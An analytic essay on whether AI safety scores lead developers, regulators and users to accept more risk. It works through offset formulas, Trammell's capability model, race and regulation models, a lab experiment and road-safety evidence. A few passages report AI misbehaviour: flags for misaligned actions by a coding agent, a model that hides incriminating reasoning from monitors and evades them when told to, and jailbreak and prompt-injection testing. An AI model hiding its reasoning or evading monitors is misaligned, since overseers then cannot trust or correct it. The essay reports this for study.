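# Do Safety Scores Lead AI Developers, Regulators and Users to Accept More Risk?

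## Safety scores, accepted risk and risk compensation

A safety score is any number or grade offered as evidence that an AI system is safe enough, such as a test result, a failure rate or a risk level. The companies that build the most advanced systems now rely partly on these scores when they decide what to train, what to let their own staff use and what to release. Risk compensation means taking more risk because one believes one is better protected. The standard example is the economist Sam Peltzman's 1975 argument that drivers largely offset the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. The question for AI is whether a better safety score leads developers, regulators and users to accept risks they would otherwise have refused.

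When a model does better on safety tests than its predecessor, the company may respond by giving it more users and more freedom to act alone. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 roughly fits this pattern. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks from Codex, the company's coding agent, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior (behavior that departs from what its developer or user intends) as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra was also the most capable model the company had ever deployed broadly. Less than four weeks later, OpenAI (2026) extended Astra's system card, the document that sets out a model's test results, to cover "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. It is hard to determine whether the better score had anything to do with the agents. Regardless, the drop in flags does not establish that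 Astra does less harm than Sol, because harm also depends on how many tasks Astra performs and how much damage it can do in a single task.

### Five kinds of score

Dangerous-capability tests measure what a model could do, or help someone do, without safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card for Anthropic's newest models, quotes a result from an exercise on biological risk. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Higher numbers on this test indicate more dangerous capability. Developers compare such results with a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the company says it needs stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can either build working exploits for unknown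 flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a novel attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach this threshold.

Safeguard metrics measure how well a protective measure works. For example, OpenAI checks whether jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing still work on a new model. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Measures of the model's own conduct count the model's actions during ordinary or simulated work, as the Codex simulation did.

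Overall risk ratings compress all of this into a word or a number. They often appear in a risk report, a company document that sets out threats, test evidence and safeguards and then gives a general judgment. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", as Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported. Some ratings come from arithmetic: one company document quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives each hazard between 1 and 64 points by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. Others come from judgment. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's method as "vibes": the numbers go up, and the company then decides whether they have crossed a line. (Mowshowitz also thinks that most of the resulting decisions are good.)

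Some safety scores come from someone other than the developer. For example, the security company Gray Swan runs a benchmark for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an agent will read. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on that benchmark.

Safety scores usually feed into decisions through a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on testing advanced models for severe risks and acting on the results. METR, a group that evaluates frontier models, introduced the idea in 2023. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve that had done so by December 2025. Most of the twelve name capability thresholds, and all describe safeguards on the use of a model.

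### From failure rate to harm

Most safety scores concern a system's failures rather than the harm those failures may cause. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) splits the expected loss from a single use of a system into three factors: the chance that the system fails, the chance that the failure leads to harm despite the controls around the system, and the severity of that harm. Testing a model helps estimate the first factor but reveals little about the other two. For example, whether a faulty refund goes through, and how large it can be, depends on the permissions and checks that the model's operator has set up.

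To get from one use to the total, multiply by the amount of use. If "severity" means the average harm per failure, counting the failures that somebody catches in time as zero, the result is short:

harm = failure rate × exposure × severity

Exposure is a system's potential to do harm through use, which depends on its capability, autonomy and access, and on its number of users and actions. To make exposure countable, the calculations below define it as the number of actions and treat extra capability or access as higher severity.

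Suppose an agent performs 10,000 actions a month and fails once in every 100, or 100 times a month. Its developer cuts the failure rate to one in 1,000, and customers now trust the agent with 500,000 actions a month. It then fails 500 times a month, five times as many failures as before, even though each action is ten times safer. The developer could have expanded use only tenfold, to 100,000 actions a month, without increasing the number of failures. At 500 failures, total harm would stay level only if the average failure became one-fifth as damaging. But an agent that has earned trust may also get access to the payments system, where a failure could do more damage.

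Rough public figures for AI as a whole show a similar pattern. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) cites Stanford AI Index counts of 233 documented incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) write in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents, that business spending on frontier AI grew by more than 300% over 2025. Incidents per dollar therefore fell steeply while the number of incidents rose. This ratio deserves little weight, because spending is a poor measure of use and incident databases miss a great deal. Trout and colleagues also see the worst cases becoming more severe, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to wrongful-death suits in 2025.

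Srivastava notes that the formula does not cover harm that occurs without a failure, when a system works exactly as designed and someone uses it to do damage. One can include misuse by counting a request that gets past the safeguards as a failure, but harm from intended behavior needs separate treatment.

### Offset

When people respond to a safety gain by taking more risk, the useful quantity is the share of the gain that they use up. Call it the offset:

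offset = 1 − (actual reduction in harm ÷ expected reduction in harm)

The expected reduction is how much harm would have fallen if everyone had kept behaving as before. Suppose harm stood at 100, and a new safeguard should have brought it down to 50 but brought it down only to 80. The expected reduction was 50 and the actual reduction was 20, so the offset is 1 − 20/50, or 60%. This is a partial offset because the safeguard still reduced harm. If harm had stayed at 100, the offset would have been full, at 100%. If harm had risen to 110, the offset would have been 120%, and total harm would have been higher than without the safeguard.

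*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay on the economics that uses AI as its running example, illustrates an offset above 100% with air travel. If airplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would fly, and there would be fewer plane crashes than there are now. The essay suggests that something similar may have happened with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method that uses people's ratings of a model's answers. By making models more reliable, the method may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable ones.

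Calculating an offset for a real AI system is difficult because the result depends on how much people would have used the system if its failure rate had not changed. For the agent with 500,000 actions, we know the failures before and after the change, but we do not know how much customers would have used it if the rate had stayed at one in 100.

| Monthly actions if the agent had not improved | Failures without the improvement | Failures expected at that same level of use | Failures observed | Offset |
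|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 10 | 500 | 544% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 500 | 44% |
| 500,000 | 5,000 | 500 | 500 | 0% |

In the top row, the improvement caused all of the growth in use and led to many more failures than it prevented. In the bottom row, use would have grown sharply anyway, and the improvement prevented 4,500 failures a month. The observed facts are the same in both rows, so a chart of scores and use rising together is not evidence of risk compensation without an argument about what would have happened without the improvement.

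### Goodhart's law, moral hazard and crowding out

Three other effects can leave people worse protected than a score suggests, and writers often run them together with risk compensation.

Goodhart's law says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In AI, according to *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026), systems end up optimized to pass the test rather than to be safe. *Safetywashing* (2024) reports that some safety benchmarks correlate with a model's general capability, so a developer can present an ordinary capability improvement as safety progress. It is sometimes hard to tell whether a better score reflects a safer model. Astra's flags could have halved because it behaves better or because monitors catch its misconduct less often, and OpenAI reports that Astra is also less likely than Sol to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. The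 evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes largely from tests that instructed it to try, so the halving probably reflects a real improvement, though its exact size is uncertain.

If a developer believes that a model's failure rate has halved and doubles the model's use, but the rate has not changed, failures double. The offset is undefined because the formula divides by the expected reduction, which is zero. There was no safety gain to offset, and the increased exposure came from a mistake that better measurement would correct. Better measurement would not prevent risk compensation after a real gain, because everyone may understand the danger and still choose to accept more of it.

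Moral hazard is taking more risk because somebody else will bear the cost. It differs from risk compensation, in which people take more risk because each use has become less dangerous or they believe it has. An insured developer, for example, may release a model more freely than an uninsured one even though the model is no safer and nobody thinks it is. Legal scholars disagree about how well insurers can restrain moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) lists cases in which insurers enforced safety codes and spread good practice, and others in which they failed to control moral hazard or encouraged superficial compliance.

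Crowding out happens when one party's safety work replaces another's. If outside researchers give a developer a good monitoring tool, the developer may cut its own monitoring team. The failure rate then falls by less than it would have if the developer had kept the team, even if the model's capability and number of users stay the same. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) reports a related result from a mathematical model of two companies, one that builds a general-purpose system and one that adapts it to a particular field. A weak safety standard that binds only the adapting company can make the final product less safe. This can happen when the builder leaves more of the safety work to the adapting company, which is now required to do it. When the regulator set suitable standards for both companies, safety and performance both improved.

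### When more risk is reasonable

People accept more plane crashes in total than in the Wright brothers' time because they benefit from the additional flying, and the same can hold for AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that each action by the agent above is worth $1 to the company and its customers, and each failure costs somebody $20. Before the improvement, the agent produced $10,000 of value and $2,000 of harm a month. Afterwards, it produces $500,000 of value and $10,000 of harm. Harm has increased fivefold, but the net benefit has risen from $8,000 to $490,000, so the company would have good reason to expand its use of the agent.

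This depends on who pays the $20. If customers bear the losses from failures, they can weigh them against their gains and stop using the agent when the losses are larger. If the failures harm people who never used the agent, such as the owners of a hacked server, those people's losses rise from $2,000 to $10,000 and they get nothing in return. The calculation also works only if money can make up for the loss, which it can't for deaths or other irreversible harms. An expansion can therefore be reasonable for a developer and its users but unreasonable for everyone else, even when they all see the same accurate score.

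At present, the developer mostly decides whether a risk is worth running. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) objects that the company selects the risk categories, sets the thresholds and judges its own safeguards sufficient, so the party whose conduct is in question also decides which risks society should tolerate. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which draws on the history of car safety, adds that the language of managed risk can make a commercially convenient level of danger look acceptable. Both arguments give a reason not to treat a developer's comfort with a risk as proof that the risk is worth running, though neither shows that developers have chosen badly.

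### What would count as evidence

If safety scores lead people to accept more risk, the effect should appear in what they do after a good score. A developer might release a model earlier, open it to more people, let it act for longer without human approval, or have staff check less of its work. The developer might also accept a smaller safety margin by letting a model come closer to a threshold or by dropping a precaution.

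Safeguards have clearly led to wider exposure in at least one case. Anthropic at first let only a handful of organizations use its Mythos-class model, saying that no existing safeguards were sufficient. Less than three months later, it released a public version with new safeguards, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology allow the company to offer Fable to all users. Safeguards ought to make wider release possible. Whether this release left the public at more or less risk depends on how well the safeguards work and on what Anthropic would have released without them.

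Some cases point the other way. In September 2026 Anthropic said a judgment about Claude Fable 5.1's biological risk was somewhat uncertain, and it kept the same biological safeguards as on Fable 5. A month earlier, in the report that raised its misalignment rating, the company said it had no plan to release a stronger internal model. Axios noted, however, that the company was not slowing development broadly.

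Risk compensation is also hard to detect because it takes time. People need a while to notice that a system has become safer and to change their habits, and a more capable model takes months to build. Until then, harm is lower. *Notes on risk compensation* warns that a safety researcher who sees no change in the month after publishing a result may therefore draw the wrong conclusion. So may anyone who compares a model's accident record just before and just after a better score.

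## When a developer spends a safety gain on more capability

Better safety work can lead a developer to make a catastrophe more likely, even if the developer understands its risks perfectly. The economist Philip Trammell's May 2024 paper, *Notes on risk compensation*, explains how. The model has one developer making one decision, with no rivals, so any change in risk comes from the developer's own response to the safety work.

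### The basic model

People outside the company first do some amount of safety work, S. The developer sees S and then chooses its level of exposure, C, which stands for how capable its system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. The developer does no safety work of its own, so the outside work can't crowd any out.

The system then either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. The chance that it is safe, which the model calls survival, is

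survival = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. If C is a tenth of S, survival is 90%. If C equals S, it is 37%. If the developer deploys nothing, C is 0 and survival is certain.

A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and any other outcome is worth C + k. The constant k is the value the developer puts on a world without its AI system, compared with a catastrophe. The units of C are the developer's own: one more unit of capability means whatever increase the developer would value at 1. Its expected utility is then

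(C + k) × e^(−C/S)

More capability raises the first factor and lowers the second. A small increase in C raises the first by a proportion of 1/(C + k) per unit and lowers the second by a proportion of 1/S. The developer should keep going until these are equal, which happens when C + k = S. So its best choice is

C = S − k

or zero if S is below k. Putting this into the survival formula gives

survival = e^(−1 + k/S)

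As S rises, k/S shrinks and survival falls toward 37%.

When k = 1, a developer with safety work S = 2 chooses capability C = 1, and the chance of survival is 61%. At S = 10 it chooses C = 9, and the chance of survival falls to 41%, because capability has grown ninefold and safety work only fivefold. If the developer had stayed at C = 1, the extra safety work would have cut the chance of catastrophe from 39% to 10%. Instead the chance rose to 59%, so the offset is 167%.

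The sign of k determines whether more safety work raises or lowers survival. If k is zero, the developer regards life without AI as no better than a catastrophe, and survival is 37% whatever the value of S, so the offset is exactly 100%. More safety work raises survival only if k is negative, meaning the developer would prefer a catastrophe to a world without AI. Trammell thinks k is typically positive, which seems right. A larger k makes the developer more cautious at every level of S (with k = 5, survival at S = 10 is 61% rather than 41%), but survival still falls as S rises.

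The developer in this example is acting rationally, because its expected utility rises from 1.21 at S = 2 to 4.07 at S = 10 even though survival falls. Other people may end up worse off. Someone who valued the existing world at 20 rather than 1 would see their expected utility fall from 12.7 to 11.8, and it would have been 20 if the developer had deployed nothing.

The size of this effect depends on the formula. In a reply to a comment, Trammell tries a different one, in which survival is 1 − C²/S. With k = 0, extra capability again fully offsets the safety gain, and survival stays at two-thirds for every S. With k = 1, the same method gives survival of 85% at S = 2 and 77% at S = 10, so safety work still backfires, but much more mildly. The percentages therefore illustrate the effect and aren't forecasts about AI.

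### Why survival eventually recovers

Real developers run out of customers, chips or profitable uses, but the basic model puts no limit on how much a developer can gain from more capability. Suppose instead C cannot exceed 9, again with k = 1.

| Safety work, S | C with no limit | Survival | C with a limit of 9 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
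| 5 | 4 | 45% | 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 9 | 41% |
| 18 | 17 | 39% | 9 | 61% |
| 90 | 89 | 37% | 9 | 90% |

With the limit, survival follows a U-shape. It starts at 100% because the technology is too dangerous to use at all, then falls as the developer finds deployment worthwhile and expands. Once C reaches 9, the developer has nothing left to gain from expanding, and all further safety work raises survival. Survival was 61% at S = 2 and doesn't return to that level until S = 18.

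Aviation has followed roughly this path. Once early improvements had got people flying, later ones made each flight much safer with little increase in recklessness, because a pilot gains almost nothing by flying dangerously.

The offset therefore depends on the starting and ending values of S. It is 167% from S = 2 to S = 10 and zero from S = 10 to S = 90. Over the whole range from 2 to 90 it is 22%, so most of the benefit remains, but that is little help if an irreversible catastrophe happens before S reaches 90.

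Trammell points out that the sudden switch at C = 9 is unrealistic. Making planes 1% safer would probably still lead to slightly more flying or slightly less care. A smoother version of the model would produce a small response at every level of safety.

### Safety work as a price cut

A shopping analogy explains why the developer takes so much of the gain as capability. If a better way of growing carrots makes them cheaper, a shopper who buys carrots and potatoes will probably buy more carrots. She may also buy more potatoes, or fewer, depending on how she values the combination.

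In the model, the developer trades off capability against survival. Doubling S lets it double C while keeping survival the same, just as a lower carrot price lets the shopper buy more carrots without giving up a potato. Safety work therefore reduces how much survival the developer must give up for more capability. With k = 0, the developer uses the entire safety gain to increase capability, and its survival stays constant. If k is positive, it increases capability even more and accepts lower survival, because each increase in capability now reduces survival by less.

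Safety work can't improve survival when C is 0, because survival is already 100% there. It can only improve survival at higher levels of C, which makes those levels more attractive. This is why safety work doesn't act as a price cut on survival.

Safety work can avoid this problem by improving the system a developer already plans to release. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer can release a modest system worth 2 with an 80% chance of survival or an ambitious one worth 4 with a 30% chance. It prefers the modest system, which has an expected value of 1.6 against 1.2. Raising the modest system's survival chance to 95% leaves the choice unchanged and makes everyone safer. If safety work instead raises the ambitious system's chance to 50%, that system's expected value becomes 2.0, so the developer switches and the chance of survival drops from 80% to 50%. *Notes on risk compensation*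 therefore recommends making the planned system safer, other things equal, but acknowledges reasons to work on the most capable systems, for instance that fewer people may be working on them.

### Accurate and inflated scores

So far the developer has known S exactly. In practice, it relies on tests, which may be wrong. Trammell finds that a developer that always believes S is twice its true value chooses C = 2S − k. The numerical cases below, which are not in the essay, extend the model to safety scores. They all use k = 1 and put no limit on C.

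| True S | What the developer believes | C | Average survival | Developer's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | S is 2 | 1 | 61% | 1.21 |
| 2 | S is 4 | 3 | 22% | 0.89 |
| 0.5 or 2, equal odds | Only the odds | 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 or 2, equal odds | The true value | 0 or 1 | 80% | 1.11 |
| 0.5 or 6, equal odds | Only the odds | 5 | 22% | 1.30 |
| 0.5 or 6, equal odds | The true value | 0 or 5 | 72% | 1.80 |

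The true S is 2, but an inflated test score leads the developer to believe it is 4. The developer then raises C from 1 to 3, and survival falls from 61% to 22%.

The inflated score also hurts the developer, whose true expected utility is 0.89, lower than the 1.00 it would get by deploying nothing. So, at least in this model, a developer has a selfish reason to want accurate tests. That reason weakens if a good score also brings in customers or satisfies a regulator, neither of which the model includes.

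Underestimating S makes survival more likely. A developer that thinks S is 1.5 when it is really 2 chooses C = 0.5, and survival is 78%. Safety work that was better than developers thought would therefore raise the chance of survival, but Trammell notes that a developer can hardly use a safety technique without knowing about it.

Overrating safety by a factor that grows as safety improves is more dangerous than overrating it by a constant factor. Suppose the developer believes safety is S², so it treats a true value of 2 as 4 and 3 as 9. When S rises from 2 to 3, the developer raises C from 3 to 8, and survival falls from 22% to 7%. If it had believed safety was 2S, survival would have fallen only to 19%. A test could cause this kind of error if its results improve faster than the system's real safety.

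Even an accurate score can lower average survival. In the table's middle pair of rows, S is either 0.5 or 2, and the developer can't tell which. Deploying would be very risky if S were 0.5, so the developer stays at C = 0 and survival is certain. With a perfect test, the developer learns half the time that S is 0.5 and stays at C = 0, and half the time that S is 2 and deploys at C = 1. The test alone therefore lowers average survival from 100% to 80%.

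If the better possible value of S is 6 instead of 2, the test has the opposite effect. Without the test, the developer now has enough to gain that it takes the risk and chooses C = 5, which makes catastrophe almost certain if S is really 0.5. A perfect test stops the developer when S is 0.5 and changes nothing when S is 6, so average survival rises from 22% to 72%. The test switches from harmful to helpful when the better value of S is about 4.3.

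An accurate score lowers survival when the developer would have held back without it, and raises survival when the developer would have gone ahead.

### When safety is what holds the developer back

The most important condition for risk compensation is that concern about safety must be what keeps the developer from adding capability. Suppose a shortage of chips limits it to C = 1. Raising S from 2 to 10 then lifts survival from 61% to 90%. Without the shortage, the same safety work lowered survival to 41%, because a developer with the same preferences had room to expand.

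Trammell illustrates the point with drugs. Heroin is apparently more enjoyable than alcohol, but far fewer people use it, largely because it is so dangerous, and it kills fewer people than alcohol does. If somebody made heroin as safe as alcohol, its use might eventually overtake alcohol's, and it might then kill more people than alcohol. Danger keeps heroin use far below what people would otherwise choose, so use has a lot of room to rise and offset a safety gain.

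One reader, commenting on *Notes on risk compensation*, doubted that danger was holding AI developers back in the same way, a condition the reader called "meaningful restraint". The reader thought developers were already going about as fast as they could and might never do otherwise, in which case safety work is simply good. Trammell largely agreed about the present but guessed that restraint would grow once developers could build systems offering enormous benefits at a large risk.

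That exchange is from 2024 and no longer describes the present accurately. Safety concerns apparently held back at least the public release of Anthropic's Mythos-class model. But a company might limit who can use its models while still training them as fast as its chips allow. A good safety score would then widen access without speeding up training. So it makes little sense to ask whether "the AI industry" compensates for risk without specifying which decision.

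The model also assumes that the developer suffers all the harm from a catastrophe. That is reasonable for human extinction but much less so for a hacked hospital or a fraud. If the developer escapes part of the damage, the effect is the same as a smaller k. This moral hazard lowers survival at any level of S at which the developer deploys, even without a safety score.

### Rivals who trade safety for performance

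The commenter who raised the issue of restraint argued that when there are several developers, the danger comes from the least worried one, since it will press ahead while the others wait. If so, tests that bring developers to a similar view of the risk could reduce the danger even if the average developer became more confident.

Robert Trager, Allan Dafoe, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Mckay Jensen and others have built a family of models in which competing developers trade safety against performance. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give each developer a choice of how much computing power to buy and how to divide it:

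performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the spending is, and α and β measure how quickly returns grow with more of it. The key quantity, θ, is positive if a more capable system is harder to make safe and negative if capability helps with safety. Capability might help where customers would refuse to buy an unsafe product, such as an unreliable self-driving car.

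A developer's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance. Its safety level is the odds that it avoids a disaster, so a level of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance. The winner receives a prize of 1 if nobody causes a disaster. If somebody does, there is no prize and everyone suffers a loss.

When the developers are identical, cheaper compute makes a disaster more likely if θ is greater than α/β. For example, suppose α and β are both 0.5, θ is 2, and a developer quadruples its spending on both safety and performance. Performance doubles. The extra safety spending would double safety by itself, but the higher performance divides it by four, so safety halves. If the developer's chance of avoiding disaster was 90%, it falls to 82%. If θ were 0.5 instead, the same increase in spending would raise the chance from 90% to 93%.

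In this example, compute became cheaper and everyone could afford more of everything, but nobody received a better safety score. If a developer's test results had also improved that year, an observer could easily blame those results for risks caused by cheaper chips.

Jensen and colleagues also find that a large enough subsidy to one developer can bring the chance of disaster arbitrarily close to zero. Once its rivals can't compete, the favored developer stops worrying about performance and spends on safety. In Trammell's model, a lone developer faces no competition and still takes large risks, because capability is valuable in itself. In the race model, a developer wants performance only to win, and the prize stays the same size however capable the winning system is. Jensen and colleagues say that their result would not strictly hold if performance had benefits beyond winning, and the performance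 of AI systems clearly does. So a developer with a comfortable lead might feel less pressure to cut corners on safety but still be tempted to take risks for more capability.

The race model can also represent misplaced confidence. Each developer has a belief about A, the productivity of safety spending, and a developer that overestimates A thinks it can be safe without spending much. An inflated safety score can lead to that belief. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the developers' beliefs are very far apart, subsidizing the more worried developer is safer than subsidizing the confident one. When the gap is modest, the reverse can be true, because helping the worried developer compete may lead the confident one to cut corners, and the worried one may not spend enough on safety to make up for it.

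According to Jensen and colleagues, earlier work by Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Trager found that revealing developers' capabilities usually reduces risk, except in an intensely competitive race where cutting corners on safety nearly guarantees victory. Publishing capability test scores can therefore change a company's behavior by showing it where its rivals stand, even if the scores provide no new information about danger.

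These results are somewhat fragile. The equations are too complicated to solve by hand, so Jensen and colleagues checked their claims by computer at a finite number of settings and did not prove them. The model also assumes that developers choose only once, at the same time, and know one another's beliefs perfectly, but real developers watch each other's releases and respond, often within weeks.

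Competition probably has two opposing effects on risk compensation. It makes even a small capability gain very valuable, so a developer held back by safety concerns has more reason to use any safety gain to push capability further. But if competition is so intense that developers already ignore safety and go as fast as they can, they can't respond to safety work by becoming less careful. Safety work would then reduce risk by its full amount, although the risk would be very high to begin with.

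### A safety floor that backfires

In the model by Laufer and colleagues, the weak standard backfires even though the two companies are a supplier and its customer, not rivals in a race.

The builder brings its general system to some level of safety, and the adapting company can add more. Revenue rises with the final safety level, and each company's cost rises with the square of what it adds. In the simplest version, with no regulation and an even split of revenue, each company adds 0.25 and the product's safety level reaches 0.50.

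Now a regulator requires the adapting company to reach at least 0.38, which is below the existing level. The builder knows that if it contributes nothing, the adapter will have to supply all 0.38 and will still make a profit. The builder would then earn 0.19, slightly more than the 0.1875 it earned before, so it stops investing and safety falls by about a quarter. With these figures, a floor between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety, and a floor below 0.375 changes nothing.

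Laufer and colleagues prove that such a floor exists in this version of the model for any fixed split that leaves both companies a share. In an example where the companies renegotiate the split after learning about the rule, a floor of 0.49 lowers safety only from 0.50 to 0.49, but the builder gets nearly 88% of the revenue. If the rule instead binds both companies, with floors of 0.5 for the builder and 1 for the finished product, safety doubles and both make more money than they did without regulation.

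A pass mark can thus reduce safety even when everyone measures safety perfectly. This result requires that the builder knows the adapter will comply, and that the adapter can make up the shortfall. The second assumption is doubtful for advanced AI. A company that builds a customer-service agent on someone else's model may be unable to fix a dangerous flaw in the model itself. It might then abandon the product, and the builder would lose revenue too, which gives the builder a reason to keep investing in safety.

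### A race in the laboratory

All of these results come from assumptions about how rational companies behave. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, put people in a similar situation. They recruited participants online and paired them, and 340 completed the experiment. Each person ran an imaginary company and chose between Safe and Unsafe development in every round.

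Safe development moved the company forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, earning 2.4 units rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. From the fifth round on, the game had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so its expected length was nine rounds. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

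At the end of the race, a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned in it. The chance of a setback was the player's share of Unsafe choices multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a player in the 60% group who had chosen Unsafe half the time faced a 30% chance.

These payoffs strongly reward small lapses. In a nine-round game against a rival who always plays Safe, with the maximum risk at 90%, a developer who also plays Safe throughout ties and earns 59 units. Playing Unsafe once wins the whole prize with a 10% chance of a setback, for an expected 99 units. The rival can make the same calculation, so both have reason to take more risk.

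Excluding the first round, participants chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60%, and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A separate measure of each person's appetite for risk did not predict Unsafe choices either.

The groups can serve as a crude test of risk compensation. If behavior had stayed the same, cutting the maximum risk from 60% to 10% would have reduced a winner's average chance of a setback from about 33.5% to 5.6%. People in the 10% group played Unsafe more often, which raises the second figure to 6.4% and offsets about 3% of the expected reduction. This estimate is rough because it applies the average rate of Unsafe play to winners, who tended to play Unsafe more often than losers. The 10% group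 was also added later and had a much larger share of South African participants than the other two groups.

More importantly, the game could not have produced a large offset. Even if everybody in the 10% group had played Unsafe in every round, the chance of a setback would have been 10%, which is an offset of 16%. Participants could do nothing equivalent to building a far more powerful system, so the experiment put a low limit on what Trammell calls C.

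The clearest pattern, in the main analysis, was that a player who had just played Safe had more than 80% higher odds of switching to Unsafe if the rival had just played Unsafe. In a second analysis, which allowed some pairs to be more reckless than others overall, the odds were about a third higher, and the increase narrowly missed statistical significance. Some of the apparent imitation may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

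The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a player's own Unsafe move, a larger lead went with higher odds of another Unsafe choice. The game's design also gives trailing players an unusual incentive. Only winners and players who tie can suffer a setback, so a player who stays behind can play Unsafe without risking one, whereas a trailing AI developer that cuts corners can still cause a disaster.

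Fernández Domingos and Han caution that these patterns came from exploratory analyses and do not establish cause and effect. Still, participants in every group chose Unsafe more than half the time, even though they knew the exact risk and had no new safety score to reassure them. A developer that expands access after a good test result may likewise be responding to a rival's launch, and companies do cite their rivals when explaining such decisions. To separate the effect of the score from the effect of competition, researchers would need to compare what developers do after good and bad scores while competition stays about the same.

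## How far people offset safety measures on roads, in sport and in medicine

Road safety offers far more evidence on risk compensation than AI does, because governments count crashes and researchers can compare drivers with and without a safety measure. How much drivers offset these measures varies widely. Seat belt laws saved many lives with little detectable change in how people drove, but taxi drivers in Munich crashed about as often with better brakes as with ordinary ones.

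### Peltzman and the car-safety rules of the 1960s

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in cars, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. These included a padded instrument panel, a steering column that absorbs energy in a crash, dual brakes, a windshield that is hard to penetrate, and a seat belt for everyone in the car. Peltzman used American accident data from 1947 to 1972 to test whether these rules had reduced deaths. He related the trend in deaths to economic and other variables to separate the effect of the rules from that of other changes on the roads.

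The finding Peltzman put forward most confidently was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate" (quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation*, 2023). *Behavioural Adaptation, Risk Compensation, Risk Homeostasis and Moral Hazard in Traffic Safety* (Vrolix, 2006) reports that he also found signs that the burden of accidents had shifted from drivers to pedestrians, and that accidents involving only property damage had increased. One would expect this pattern if drivers had become less careful. A padded instrument panel protects the people in the car but not anyone the car hits.

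If the rules did not reduce deaths at all, the offset was 100%, whatever reduction engineers had expected. But calculating any offset requires an estimate of how many people would have died without the rules. Suppose, with invented figures, that engineers expected the rules to save 10,000 lives a year, and 50,000 people died in a year with the rules in force. If 50,000 would have died without them, the offset is 100%. If 55,000 would have died, the rules saved 5,000 lives and the offset is 50%.

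Critics challenged this part of the study. In Joksch and Peltzman's *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), which includes Peltzman's reply, Joksch built a trend model of pedestrian deaths to illustrate how such models can mislead. Robertson (1977), in *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed out that several other researchers had found that seat belts and safer car designs greatly reduced occupant deaths.

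Later studies found much less offsetting than Peltzman did. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some, but the engineering benefits appeared to be much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's own model with richer data and found that the safety rules had substantially reduced deaths, with little or no sign of offsetting. Some drivers probably do take more risks in safer cars, but Peltzman's conclusion that this cancelled the whole benefit is probably wrong.

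### Wilde's fixed target

Peltzman's theory leaves the size of the offset open. The psychologist Gerald Wilde thinks it is close to 100% in the long run. In *Safety Incentive Programmes* and a companion article, Wilde (2011) argues that people have a target level of risk and adjust their behavior until the risk they perceive matches it, much as a thermostat holds a room at a set temperature. He calls this risk homeostasis.

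Wilde gives the example of a cigarette that causes half as many deaths per cigarette smoked. Smokers who held back only for their health would smoke twice as much, fewer people would quit, and more would start. According to Wilde, the only lasting remedy is to change how much risk people want to take. He cites a German company scheme that paid truck and van drivers a bonus of 350 marks for every half-year without an accident that was their fault. Direct accident costs fell to less than a third of their previous level in the first year and stayed there for over three decades.

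Some of Wilde's evidence is fairly strong. In Finland, researchers put reflector posts along randomly chosen stretches of highway totaling 548 km and compared them with 586 km without posts. People drove faster in the dark where there were posts, and the accident rate per kilometer did not fall. The faster driving seems to have offset all or nearly all of the posts' safety benefit.

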